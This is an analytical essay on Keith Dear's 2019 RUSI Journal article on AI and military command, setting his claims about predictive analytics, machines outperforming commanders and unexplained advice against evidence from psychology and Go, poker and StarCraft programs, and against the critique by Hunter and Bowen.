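# Keith Dear's "Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making" (RUSI Journal, 2019)

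## Keith Dear and the case for more science in command, to 2019

*Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making* is an article about military command that Keith Dear, an intelligence officer in the Royal Air Force (RAF), published in the *RUSI Journal* in late 2019. Dear expected AI to let armed forces act earlier, to beat people at a growing number of decisions, and to produce correct advice that nobody could easily explain. In the short term, he expected it to make commanders state their assumptions. The same year he wrote a longer companion piece, *More Science, Less Art*, for the RAF's *Air and Space Power Review*. There he laid out much of the groundwork for the article, explaining where he thought military decisions went wrong and why he thought automation would expose the faults.

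The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) is a British defence and security think tank that the Duke of Wellington founded in 1831. In *Our Purpose*, RUSI describes itself as independent. Dear's article appeared in a special issue of the RUSI Journal about AI. He edited the issue with Ali Hossaini, an artist and philosopher who has co-directed National Gallery X, a King's College London partnership on the future of art and cultural institutions. They also wrote the introduction, *The AI Special Issue* (2019).

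Dear was by then a wing commander, the RAF's equivalent of a lieutenant colonel. He worked on innovation at Joint Forces Command and held fellowships at RUSI and at Oxford's Changing Character of War Programme. RUSI's *Dr Keith Dear* lists service in Iraq, three deployments to Afghanistan and an exchange posting with the US Air Force as a specialist on the Russian air force. He had completed an Oxford doctorate in experimental psychology in 2018, with a thesis, according to King's College London, on whether "watching eyes" affect behaviour. His complaint about commanders reflects this training and is essentially psychological.

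### The staff and the machine

A commander usually works with a staff, which gathers reports, estimates what the enemy can do, drafts possible courses of action and works out the fuel, ammunition and timing for each. The commander then makes the command decision, which is the choice of what the force should do, and is responsible for it. Intelligence officers work near the start of this process, using the reports to assess the enemy.

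People who must judge quickly use mental shortcuts, which psychologists call heuristics. The systematic errors these shortcuts cause are called biases. An officer who survived an ambush at a bridge may overestimate the risk of ambush at bridges for years, because the memory comes easily to mind.

Machine learning means building a program by fitting it to data or experience instead of writing its rules by hand. Given thousands of reports that analysts have marked urgent or routine, the program adjusts its internal numbers until its sorting matches theirs. How much authority to give the trained program is a separate decision. A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot act without their decision, and "out of the loop" if the system decides alone.

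### Hundreds of reports, and time for forty

Dear begins with the volume of data. He cites an estimate that by 2020 there would be some 5,200 gigabytes for every person alive, which he converts into 18.5 million books each. That allows about 280 kilobytes a book, which is reasonable for a short book in plain text, but much of the world's data is video and machine records that nobody would read as prose. Dear gives a more useful figure in *A Very British AI Revolution in Intelligence is Needed*, an October 2018 article for the online magazine War on the Rocks: the US Air Force recorded some 37 years of video in 2011. Much of what the US military collected went unanalysed.

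Dear thinks the detail of data matters as much as its quantity. In 2008 the intelligence staff of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan relied heavily on an Asia Foundation survey to judge whether operations were winning over undecided Afghans. The survey reported opinion by large regions, but Dear saw the war as driven by local feuds and grievances, so the regional figures were almost useless to the staff. He contrasts them with research that Eli Berman, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro collected in *Small Wars, Big Data* (2018). One study of 250 villages found that aid projects reduced violence only after twelve months of consistent work, and only where violence had been moderate beforehand. Another found that aid may have brought stability to Taliban-controlled areas but seemed to increase violence in government-held ones. A commander who spread aid evenly across a region could therefore reduce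 violence in one district and increase it in another.

This is the best evidence in the article, but this kind of social science is slow. Measuring an effect that appears after twelve months takes at least a year, and few headquarters in Afghanistan stayed that long.

Dear argues that automating a task requires first describing how people do it, and he uses his own job as the example. Hundreds of intelligence reports arrive on a given topic, often after a first filter by region, state or technology. The officer scans the titles for key words and phrases and triages perhaps 30 to 40 reports on a good day, so most go unread, often after only a glance at the title. The officer then skims, prints or sets aside 10 to 20 of the triaged reports, looking for anything that is relevant to the area in question, that fits or breaks a pattern, or that points to an attack when combined with other information.

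Each step depends on an unstated rule, such as which key words to look for, what counts as a break in the pattern, or how many hints add up to a warning. An officer can work for years without stating these rules, but a programmer has to spell them out first, and colleagues can then dispute them. Dear thought software could in time do most of this work. He pointed to programs that already wrote routine local news stories, and to the language model that OpenAI held back in February 2019 for fear it would be used for propaganda. He argued that if engineers adapted such models to look for evidence of an enemy's capability, opportunity and intent, the models would begin to produce useful intelligence reports without a human involved in the analysis.

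Dear allows for both expert systems, whose rules people write, and machine-learning programs, but his argument about explicit logic fits only expert systems well. A machine-learning program can copy an officer's selections from a record of past ones without anyone stating a rule, and it will copy the officer's blind spots too. Its builders must still say what counts as a good selection and how they will check for one, which adds rigour, though less than Dear promises.

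In his War on the Rocks article, Dear also called for the Ministry of Defence to commit to automating 60 per cent of its intelligence collection, processing and analysis by 2025, which he said was less than industry thought possible. He cites estimates from the consultancy McKinsey that existing technology could automate 64 per cent of data collection and 69 per cent of data processing. Neither figure covers analysis, and later in the article he narrows the target to collection, processing and routine updates. He recalls that in Basra in 2005 he took weeks to realise that reports of an insurgent in two parts of the city concerned two men with the same name. This anecdote fits the narrower target, because matching names to places is clerical work that computers do well.

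Dear also wrote that algorithms drawing on far more information about past wars would test commanders' assumptions. He thought commanders might end up "on the loop", watching and stepping in only when something went wrong, because a commander in the loop slows everything to human speed. He supported this with the example of chess, where for some years a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but later the human partner was the one introducing errors. Unlike war, chess has fixed rules and an undisputed result.

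### Military judgement and the kingfisher

Commanders usually answer the case for more science by saying that war calls for military judgement. Dear describes military judgement as the heuristics and biases that an officer has accumulated in previous conflicts. That experience may well be valuable, but he objects that rank protects it from scrutiny. In a rigid hierarchy, when a senior commander presents a plan as the product of a personal gift, a junior officer cannot question the plan without also questioning the gift. It becomes hard, in the cricketing phrase he uses, to play the ball and not the man. If the commander instead says that the enemy will defend the bridge because they defended the last two, a captain can point out, without insulting the commander, that the last two had a garrison nearby.

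The favourite image of the gift comes from T. E. Lawrence, the British officer who fought alongside the Arab forces in their revolt against Ottoman rule. Lawrence wrote in 1920 that officers can learn nine-tenths of tactics from books. He compared the other, "irrational tenth" to a kingfisher darting over a pool, and thought it was what put generals to the test. Dear argues that nine-tenths of a commander's decision ought to rest on evidence, with its assumptions stated and with measures that could show it to be wrong. He denies that the remaining tenth is irrational, because a commander who does the unexpected is still acting on a calculation and can state it. The commander has either put different odds on events than the enemy and received wisdom would, or reasoned a step further about what each side expects of the other. For example, a commander might land on the worse beach because the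 enemy, thinking such a landing mad, has left that beach unguarded.

Lawrence meant something else. In the next sentence of *The Evolution of a Revolt*, which Dear leaves out, he says that only instinct can secure the tenth: instinct that thought has sharpened, by practising the stroke until in a crisis it comes like a reflex. Just before, he remarks that troops have a "felt" element which figures cannot express. Yet the same essay holds as explicit a piece of military reasoning as Dear could wish for. Lying ill in a tent for ten days, Lawrence reckoned that the Turks had perhaps 140,000 square miles to hold and would need a fortified post of at least twenty men for every four of them. He concluded that they needed some 600,000 men. (His own figures give 700,000, and anyone can check, which is rather Dear's point.)

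So Lawrence supports Dear on the nine-tenths and contradicts him on the tenth. Dear offers no evidence on whether a trained reflex is compressed reasoning. If it is, a commander can explain it, at least afterwards, and Dear is right. If it instead responds to cues that the commander never put into words, the explanation the staff receives may be made up later, and a rule that requires one will favour officers who argue well over officers who judge well.

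### The baby and the bathwater

Dear's main historical example is effects-based operations, a doctrine that American commanders had tried and dropped. Under this doctrine, planners choose attacks by their predicted consequences instead of by how much they destroy. In *Effects-Based Operations*, Deptula (2001) gives the simple example of shutting down the power grid that feeds Baghdad's air defences, which takes much less force than destroying every part of those defences. David Deptula, a US Air Force officer, had planned attacks in the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War. The plan for the campaign's first 24 hours listed more than 150 separate targets. The aim was to stop whole systems from working before Iraq could repair or replace them.

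Planners ran into trouble when they extended the approach from power grids to societies. US Joint Forces Command, which developed concepts for all the American services, built methods for charting an enemy's political, economic and social systems and forecasting how a blow to one would affect the others. In August 2008 its commander, General James Mattis, ended their use at the command. In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, he argued that war involves too many variables, and an enemy with too much free will, for anyone to predict the results of an action accurately. He also complained that the jargon confused subordinates and that the method led headquarters to demand endless information. As a warning, he cited Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah, after which several assessments named overreliance on effects-based ideas as a main cause of the Israeli army's poor performance.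 He still thought the approach useful for closed systems such as power grids and railways.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, backed him in an article whose title said there had been no baby in the bathwater. Van Riper also approved of Deptula's way of picking targets, but he argued that the links between the parts of an economy or a social group are loose and keep changing, and that effects cascade in ways no computer could follow. Airmen defended the idea. Carpenter and Andrews (2009), two Air Force colonels, conceded that one version of it had failed because it promised certainty, but they wanted to keep the rest. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* (2013) blamed the ban largely on ground forces' fears for their budgets and standing. That is the airmen's account of a quarrel between services. Van Riper's praise for Deptula's original targeting method suggests that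 the two camps disagreed less about bombing power stations than their tone implies.

Dear calls Mattis's ban a necessary corrective at the time, but thinks it also discarded the useful habit of writing down before an attack what one expects it to do. He compares the armed forces with the investment firm Bridgewater, whose founder Ray Dalio made staff lay out the assumptions and logic behind every decision so that the firm could learn from its mistakes. When military predictions failed, Dear says, the armed forces abandoned the framework instead of correcting the logic. In his experience, some senior officers then stopped feeling any need to predict the outcome of an attack and fell back on gut feeling. He thinks newer British labels such as "Joint Action" and "Information Advantage" revive the old idea with less clarity.

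Dear has a point, but it is narrower than he claims. Mattis kept regular assessments of progress and asked for constant feedback, and Adams (2020) notes that "effects" remain part of American operational design even though most doctrine has dropped the concept. Planners still asked what an attack was for after the ban. If anything was lost, it was forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong, and Dear offers only his own experience as evidence that losing them did harm. His comparison with Bridgewater is also shaky. An investment firm makes many bets and often learns quickly from the market whether they were right, whereas a headquarters makes few attacks that resemble one another, against an enemy who changes his habits after each.

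Dear worried in print that he might be repeating an old mistake. He recalls that in the 1990s and early 2000s, better sensors had led air forces to believe they could know an enemy completely. Some theorists imagined that bombing could be precise enough to amount to mind control. The American air planner John Warden pictured the enemy as a body that an attacker could blind or paralyse. Dear traces a line from such thinking to the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003, and to insurgencies in Iraq and Afghanistan that were not blinded or paralysed. He wants predictions expressed as probabilities, with the reasoning shown. An officer who gives a raid a 70 per cent chance of success may be wrong that day and still prove reliable over a hundred raids, provided that somebody records the results. He and a colleague, John Hetherington, had been writing since 2016 about how to score intelligence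 forecasts for accuracy.

Dear never quite answered Van Riper. Van Riper's difficulty was with the way effects multiply through a society whose parts keep rearranging themselves, and 5,200 gigabytes of data per person describes only the parts. Stating a forecast of those effects in probabilities is honest, but it doesn't make the forecast good. Dear still thought it more dangerous to let commanders believe that everything is uncertain and that their instincts therefore count for more than evidence. He therefore advised the RAF to start with people, through statistical training, careers for specialists in data and behaviour, and campaign plans that contain testable hypotheses. He wrote that the service needed to limit "natural stupidity" before it brought in AI.

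## The 2019 article: four claims and their evidence

"Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making" discusses the machines that the armed forces could turn to once they had limited their natural stupidity. Its four claims concern earlier intervention, machines that outperform people, advice that is correct but hard to explain, and assumptions that commanders would have to state. Dear supported these ideas in *More Science, Less Art* and in an interview the following spring, drawing largely on psychology and the board game Go.

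### Warning before the tanks move

Dear uses "cognitive manoeuvre" to mean using predictive analytics to intervene much earlier. Predictive analytics are statistical estimates of what people or organisations will do next, based on large amounts of data. Manoeuvre usually means moving forces to where the enemy is weak before the enemy can respond. Cognitive manoeuvre gives an advantage in time, because a force that can predict an opponent's decision can act before the opponent expects anyone to.

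Staffs watching for an attack traditionally look for moving tanks, recalled personnel and bursts of signals from important headquarters. By the time these appear, the enemy has usually decided to attack. In his companion piece, Dear suggested that a leader's way of speaking might be an earlier and more reliable sign of hostile intent. Software could look for this sign in television appearances, webcam and CCTV footage, and intercepted calls.

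He based this on research into "integrative complexity", a score for how far a speaker recognises and connects several sides of an issue. A leader who talks in black-and-white terms scores low. In 1988 the psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Susan Bluck reported on nine surprise attacks of the twentieth century and found that the attackers' scores had dropped between about three months and a few weeks beforehand. Several weeks' warning of an attack would be very useful to a headquarters.

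But a study that starts from nine attacks can't show how often leaders talk this way and then don't attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts follow various leaders for a total of 2,000 months, ten of them just before an attack. The software raises the alarm in nine of those ten months, but it also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other months, or about 100 times. Only about one alarm in twelve is then real, and a commander who acts on every alarm will provoke many people who had no plans to fight.

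Rarity also makes such software hard to build. SCSP's *AI for Strategic Warning* (2025), from an American think tank, lists scarce and inconsistent data as one of the two main obstacles to predicting geopolitical events with AI. The events are rare, their triggers can be random, and in some regions nobody collects the data. Dear's most attractive comparison comes from economics, which doesn't have this problem. He quotes Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's chief economist, on an index of public mood built from Spotify downloads and song lyrics. The index tracked consumer spending at least as well as an established survey of consumer confidence. Dear wanted a wartime equivalent of the real-time map of the economy that Haldane hoped to build. But people shop every day, so an economist can check a spending forecast within weeks and try again.

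Dear has better evidence that computers can judge personality. He cites a 2015 study by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, which compared personality judgements made by a computer with those made by people. The computer used only the pages that volunteers had "liked" on Facebook. Its judgements correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' answers to a personality questionnaire, against 0.49 for a friend's judgements. The computer did better, but a correlation of 0.56 accounts for less than a third of the variation between people. The study also measured general traits, and knowing that a military commander is anxious or conscientious isn't enough to predict which week he will cross a border.

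Intervening early also requires a way to change the other side's mind. Dear cites an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 American elections. Robert Bond and colleagues estimated that a message encouraging people to vote produced about 340,000 extra votes, mostly through the users' friends, though the effect on any one person was tiny. Dear also recounts how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica boasted that it had helped raise Ted Cruz's support from 5 to 35 per cent in the 2016 Republican primaries, but he says nobody can prove that the firm caused this. An election campaign can benefit from persuading one voter in two hundred, but deterring an attack may require persuading one particular person, who has advisers and probably doesn't rely on Facebook for such decisions.

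Cognitive manoeuvre would bring psychologists and statisticians into the warning staff, and commanders would be expected to act on a probability weeks before there was anything to photograph. Their judgement would also be harder to check. If a force moves ships because the software predicts an attack, and no attack comes, it may be unclear whether the ships deterred one or nobody had planned one. Dear wanted military predictions that evidence could prove wrong, but successful early intervention prevents some of that evidence from appearing.

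### Go, poker and the loop

Dear argues that commanders leave the loop because machines outperform them in more and more domains, without anyone having to order them out. He used the example of AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, to explain in 2020 why people should take this seriously.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player often has around 250 legal moves, so no computer can follow every possibility to the end. DeepMind narrowed the search with two neural networks, which are programs containing millions of numbers that training adjusts. It trained a "policy network" on some 30 million positions from games between strong human players to predict such players' moves. It then had a version of this network play against itself, and used the results to train a "value network" to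 estimate the chance of winning from any position. During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead along the moves that the policy network rated likely. It scored the positions it reached, partly with the value network and partly by playing quick games from them to the end, and searched further where the scores were good. It then played the move it had explored most.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Many researchers had thought such a win was ten years off.

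AlphaGo's method somewhat resembles military staff work. The Forge, an Australian defence website, compares it with the planning process of Australia's armed forces. Planners hold a model of the situation in their heads, aided by maps and diagrams, while AlphaGo's model is a set of numbers in a network. AlphaGo judges every position by the probability of victory, which fits the old military principle of choosing an aim and sticking to it. But a headquarters has no equivalent of the millions of finished games used to train AlphaGo's value network to recognise a winning position. AlphaGo also won without cognitive manoeuvre. As Engelsberg Ideas' *Will machines make strategy?* points out, it relied on memory and on searching ahead, and had no insight into Lee's mind.

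Go also lets both players see the whole board. Poker is a better test in this respect because players can't see each other's cards. In early 2017 Libratus, a program by the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm and his students at Carnegie Mellon University, played four leading professionals at a two-player form of the game. Nautilus' *Computers Beat Humans at Poker. Next Up* reports that after 120,000 hands over 20 days Libratus was ahead by $1,776,250 in simulated money. It had taught itself by playing trillions of hands, and had learned to bluff. But it could play only one opponent at a time, and it needed a supercomputer with over 7,000 times the processing power of a good laptop. By July 2019, before Dear's article appeared, Sandholm and Noam Brown had overcome both limits with Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at tables of six and had trained on a single server.

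Another DeepMind program, AlphaStar, beat a leading professional, MaNa, at StarCraft II, a war game in which the players move at the same time and cannot see most of the map. AlphaStar won its first five games against him, then lost a live rematch in which it had to move its view around the map as people do. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, thought AlphaStar's and AlphaGo's victories raised the question of delegating strategic decisions to machines.

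So by late 2019 machines had beaten experts at games with hidden cards, bluffing, several opponents and time pressure. Each of these had once seemed a reason why computers would struggle. Dear infers that military decisions will go the same way, but all these games share the fixed rules and undisputed results of chess. (Scholars later made this their main objection.)

Evidence from outside games also supports him. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or simple statistical formulas made better predictions about matters such as diagnoses and parole. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies and found that the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, with experts clearly more accurate in only a small minority of studies. These were routine judgements, each with many past cases to learn from. A headquarters makes many such judgements too, such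 as which convoy will be late, which engine will fail or which report is a duplicate. The case for taking humans out of the loop is much stronger for these than for choosing where to attack.

The Pentagon had drawn a different lesson from games. According to RAND's *What Chess Can Teach Us About the Future of AI and War* (2020), Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary, used "centaur" chess, in which people and computers play as a team, to promote a strategy built on such teams. Dear had already noticed that the human players in centaur chess had become a source of mistakes.

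Whether a human partner helps depends partly on whether their overrides correct more of the machine's errors than they introduce. In an invented example, a headquarters faces 100 decisions, each with one right option and one wrong one, and the machine alone chooses correctly 90 times. A commander who overrides it 20 times and is right 5 times corrects 5 errors but spoils 15 good answers, so the number of correct decisions falls to 80. A commander who overrides it 10 times and is right 8 times raises the number to 96.

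With two options, then, overriding helps whenever more than half of the overrides are right. A commander who overrode this machine at random would be right only one time in ten, so the commander has to be good at telling the machine's mistakes from its correct answers. If the machine improves to 99 correct answers in 100, the commander has only one mistake to find and still has to be right in more than half of the overrides. Better machines therefore push people out of decision-making even if people get no worse at it, which is the strongest argument for Dear's prediction. The argument fails wherever commanders know something that the machine doesn't, such as that a sensor is broken or that a promise to an ally rules out one of the options.

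People may be poor at this kind of supervision. *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* warns that members of the armed forces are likely to trust an AI system over themselves and their colleagues. It cites a 1999 experiment in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform tasks on a flight simulator, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, although their instruments showed the problem, compared with 97 per cent for those without an aid. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It weakens the case for keeping a person in the loop as a safeguard. But it also undermines the argument for removing the person, because a headquarters that has used a machine for some years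 can't fairly judge what its officers would have done without one.

### An order without a reason

In the second game against Lee, which AlphaGo won, it played its 37th move where professionals thought a stone was wrong at that stage of the game. Some commentators took the move for a mistake. According to War on the Rocks, AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. AlphaGo chose it because its search had scored the resulting positions highly.

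Dear discussed such "other-worldly" moves in May 2020, when the journalist Dominic Nicholls interviewed him for Addington Word's *Artificial intelligence ‘could be worth a thousand Napoleons’ to the military*. He said that much of AI is a black box, whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose reasons they cannot readily understand. He imagined a strategic headquarters in the run-up to a war, where an AI system recommends something no officer would have thought of. In this scenario, wargames suggest that the system is usually right. Dear asked, "Do we risk lives?" but did not answer the question.

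The opacity depends on how the system is built. *Trust in AI*, a RUSI paper by Balis and O'Neill (2022), notes that expert systems, which follow written rules, are precise and can show their reasoning, but suit well-defined problems. Neural networks cope better with the incomplete data and changing conditions that commanders mostly face, but their knowledge is spread across their numerical parameters, which makes their reasoning harder to trace. Headquarters will often have to accept a less explicable system to get a more useful one.

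In the interview, Dear takes his title phrase from a comparison with Prussia. He says the French relied on a commander's natural flair, while the Prussians kept losing and decided they needed a system to produce "a thousand Napoleons" instead of waiting for another Frederick the Great. They gave headquarters officers narrow, specialised jobs, so that good decisions depended less on one person's talent. "That's what we're trying to do with AI," he told Nicholls.

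The comparison works well for reliability but poorly for unexplained orders. A Prussian staff officer could give reasons for a plan, and other officers with the same training could find fault with them. A thousand Napoleons giving orders that nobody understood would have left the Prussians with the French problem on a larger scale.

Go players studied the strange moves afterwards and often worked out what they were for. Libratus sometimes raised with weak cards after its opponent had raised. Sandholm said he would teach his ten-year-old daughter not to make that move, but he could explain that it catches bluffs. Jason Les, one of the professionals who lost, expected to become a better player as a result. A good move may therefore be hard to explain only for a while, but a commander may have an hour to understand it rather than the weeks that the players had.

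It is also hard to know beforehand whether advice is correct. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated as improbable as its own famous one. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said afterwards that the program went wrong at move 79, when its value network still put its chance of winning at about 70 per cent. The estimate collapsed only around move 87, so anyone relying on it would have been misled for about eight moves. A good record in wargames can mislead in a similar way, because most of it will come from ordinary recommendations, and Dear is asking about an extraordinary one.

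Balis and O'Neill want commanders to learn enough about their artificial teammates to challenge them, and think headquarters may need a different size, location and mix of people. They replace Lawrence's kingfisher, his image for a lone flash of genius, with a flock of starlings. Their advice on training is sensible, but even an officer who understands neural networks perfectly well can't tell from the network why it produced a particular order. To find the reason, the headquarters needs time to test the advice by changing the inputs and seeing how the answer changes.

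Dear also worried in the interview that an enemy would have such systems too. He said experiments show that people make errors when somebody presents information in a particular way or overloads them with it. In a well-known example from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told participants about a disease expected to kill 600 people. They could choose a programme that would save 200 for certain or a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same choice to another group in terms of deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble.

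A commander who reads that a withdrawal will "save 200" may therefore choose differently from one who reads that it will "lose 400". Dear feared that AI could find such weaknesses in a decision-making process, or in an individual commander, faster than human analysts could. He compared psychologists and AI researchers to the physicists of the Manhattan Project. The experiments support a smaller claim, that large groups lean in a predictable direction, and more than a quarter of the first group gambled anyway. To steer a particular general, an enemy would have to know that general's habits and also control what the staff wrote. Dear also thought that AI might make the world more stable, since more transparency about what was happening should reduce uncertainty.

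### Comparing the commander with the machine

Dear expected the most immediate change to affect commanders, who would have to state their mental models, the assumptions about cause and effect behind their decisions. The staff can compare a commander's view with an automated estimate only if both are in the same form. A remark such as "I don't like the look of that ridge" is too vague to compare, so the commander has to say what will happen, by when, how likely it is and why.

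Suppose a commander gives an 80 per cent chance that the enemy's reserve will stay where it is until dusk, because it did so twice last week. The software gives 40 per cent. The staff can now ask whether last week resembles today. They can also remove a report of fresh fuel deliveries from the software's data and see whether its estimate rises. At dusk they can score both forecasts, for instance by squaring the gap between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the reserve stayed and 0 if it moved. A lower score is better. If the reserve has moved, the commander scores 0.64 and the software 0.16. If it has stayed, the commander scores 0.04 and the software 0.36. One evening proves little, but after a few hundred such forecasts the staff would know which forecasts to trust on which questions.

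This works even if the machine is a black box, because comparing predictions by score does not require knowing how the machine reached its own. Some commanders will find it hard to accept that they must give reasons when the machine does not have to.

Dear cites two books to support the value of explicit predictions. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb treat AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. In *Homo Prospectus* (2016), the psychologist Martin Seligman and three co-authors put the ability to imagine and weigh possible futures at the centre of human intelligence. Both books support the view that a good decision contains a forecast, but neither shows that AI will make generals write their forecasts down. The economists also make a point that suits Dear less well. They think cheaper prediction makes human judgement more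 valuable, because someone must still decide, for example, how many lives a bridge is worth.

A commander can also avoid giving an independent forecast, for example by looking at the software's estimate first and then believing they had thought the same all along. A headquarters that wants a fair comparison must therefore collect the commander's forecast before showing the machine's. Software that drafts whole plans makes this harder, because a commander who picks one of its plans may never have formed a mental model of their own. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines one such system, COA-GPT, an experimental tool that generates several courses of action for a commander and staff.

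Dear limits this benefit to the short term, presumably because he expects machines to outperform people in one domain after another. If so, the two should be compared before deciding to take people out of the loop. A headquarters that recorded each disagreement would learn how many times its commanders overrode the machine and how many times they were right to do so. The invented example depended on those two numbers, and Dear's 2019 article does not give them for any real headquarters.

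## How defence scholars answered, 2019 to 2024

Dear expected machines to replace commanders in one kind of decision after another. Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen called such predictions dangerously wrong in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023). Both worked at the University of Leicester, where Hunter studied nuclear politics and Bowen studied strategic theory and space warfare. They argue that machine learning lacks the kind of reasoning that command requires, in tactics as well as strategy, and that more data or computing power will not supply it.

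They cite Dear's article in five of their 128 notes, and the references span the whole article. They cite Kenneth Payne's book *I, Warbot* (2021) more than a dozen times, so Dear was hardly their main opponent. Few other scholars seem to have engaged directly with his article. James Johnson and Thomas Simpson, who wrote on very similar questions, do not mention him, and their work belongs to a wider debate about AI in command.

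### The other side of the hill

Hunter and Bowen's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of inference. Induction generalises from past cases, as when we conclude that an enemy who rested for a day after each of ten attacks will probably rest after the eleventh. Abduction infers the best explanation of a case that may be new. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described it in three steps: we observe a surprising fact; if a certain hypothesis were true, the fact would be a matter of course; so we have reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The Duke of Wellington, RUSI's founder, described something similar when he called the business of war guessing what was at the other side of the hill.

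According to Hunter and Bowen, decisions in war require abduction, while machine learning relies on induction. They argue that neither can replace the other, so making a machine-learning system bigger doesn't give it the kind of logic war requires. The computer scientist Erik Larson prompted their argument with *The Myth of AI* (2021), which makes a similar case about AI in general.

The claim about war is too broad as it stands. Hunter and Bowen say that command takes several kinds of inference and "the good judgement to know when to use each one", in a passage that William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College quote in Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*. So even on their account, some of command is induction, such as estimating when a convoy will arrive. But they also count a great deal as command. The topics they discussed on a podcast, Angry Planet's *The Horror of AI Generals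 Making Command Decisions*, include the claim that "targeting things is a command decision". In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Simpson describes the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can engage incoming missiles between 1.5 and 5.5 kilometres away without a person approving each engagement. The gun does not need to infer a missile's purpose to do this. If it makes a command decision when it picks a target, then some command decisions need no abduction.

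The claim about machines conflates how a program learns with what it can do afterwards. AlphaGo's networks generalised from past games, but its search then used the rules to work out where particular moves would lead, which is deduction. People also learn from experience and then reason about things they have never encountered.

Part of abduction is routine arithmetic. Suppose, with invented figures, that an enemy division's radios fall silent. The staff put the chance of a broken relay at 60 per cent, of a withdrawal at 30 per cent and of preparations for an attack at 10 per cent. Then a drone films bridging equipment moving forward. The staff would expect to see that 80 per cent of the time before an attack, but only 5 per cent in the other two cases. Multiplying the two figures for each explanation gives 3 per cent for the relay, 1.5 for the withdrawal and 8 for the attack. These add up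 to 12.5, so the chance that the enemy is preparing an attack is now 8 divided by 12.5, or 64 per cent.

A computer can do this sum, which statisticians call Bayes' rule, as well as any officer. But the sum covers only the explanations someone has listed. It would miss a fourth, such as that the enemy has staged both the silence and the bridges to pin down the commander's reserve. Hunter and Bowen's argument is strongest here, and it depends on whether a machine can think of that fourth explanation.

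Doctors have this problem with every puzzling patient. In a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases and asked for possible diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each. The language model GPT-4, working alone, scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had only their usual reference sources. Doctors who could consult the model did barely better than those who couldn't. By any ordinary definition the model was performing abduction, though it had learned from past text. The cases were tidier than problems in war, because somebody had already gathered the relevant facts and nobody was trying to deceive the doctors.

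Hunter and Bowen limit their argument to "narrow" AI, which handles particular tasks. They say that general AI exists only in science fiction and, citing Larson, that no known research programme could lead to it. They submitted the article on 3 November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but had seen the new systems by the time the journal accepted it the following July. They cite the software company Palantir's AI platform for defence and a paper showing that generative models get worse when trained on their own output. They evidently did not think language models changed their argument.

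Barry and Wilcox say generative AI is capable of induction but not abduction, which they define as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable". That definition describes a situation rather than a way of reasoning, and people can't infer the unknowable either. Pfaff (2026) sees the machine's role differently. *Fighting with Data*, from the same college's press, describes command systems in which machines generate candidate explanations while people interpret them and decide.

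The War College has also tried language models on staff work. An article in Military Strategy Magazine describes experiments with Army staff officers at US Northern Command, in which the models were unreliable at calculating, reasoning about geography and remembering material over long periods. These faults are serious in a planner, but they do not amount to lacking a form of logic. Engineers can connect a model to a calculator, a map and a store of records, and can train a better model, the remedy that Hunter and Bowen rule out.

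Dear had already answered part of this in his reply to Lawrence's kingfisher. If commanders can always state the calculation behind an unexpected move, the staff can add a commander's explanation to the list and let the software weigh it against the others. Dear did not take this last step himself, and it still requires the commander to think of the explanation, which is a larger role than Dear seemed to expect commanders to keep.

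### What the Go program missed

Much of the optimism about machine command came from games. Hunter and Bowen reject this evidence more completely than most sceptics do. They agree with Adam Aycock and William Glenney that "AlphaGo ain't warfare, and it ain't strategy", but find this too generous because Aycock and Glenney don't examine the program's logic. They also accuse optimists of choosing convenient games, since many manual wargames are carefully designed to simulate friction, the delays and small failures that spoil plans, and to cover more than the battle itself.

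They identify undecidability as the biggest hurdle for AI, and cite a 2019 proof about the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Alex Churchill and colleagues showed that players can arrange the cards so that a game carries out any computation, so no general procedure can always tell who will win, even when neither player has any choices left. This is a poor argument against machine commanders because it applies equally to human ones. People play *Magic* well without solving every possible position, and a program might too.

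Their other example is much better. They cite a February 2023 report by the journalist Richard Waters about Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur who won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the best Go programs. Pelrine slowly surrounded one of KataGo's groups with a large ring of stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere. KataGo did not defend the group even when the ring was nearly complete. Pelrine thought a human player would have easily spotted the danger.

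An army that judged KataGo by its record would have trusted it completely, but that record came from opponents who played Go in the normal way, and an enemy at war will look for unusual tactics. An AI pilot that, as Simpson recounts, beat a human 5–0 in simulated dogfights had a similar weakness. Hunter and Bowen credit Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay with pointing out that a simpler threat had fooled the program after it adapted to complex ones.

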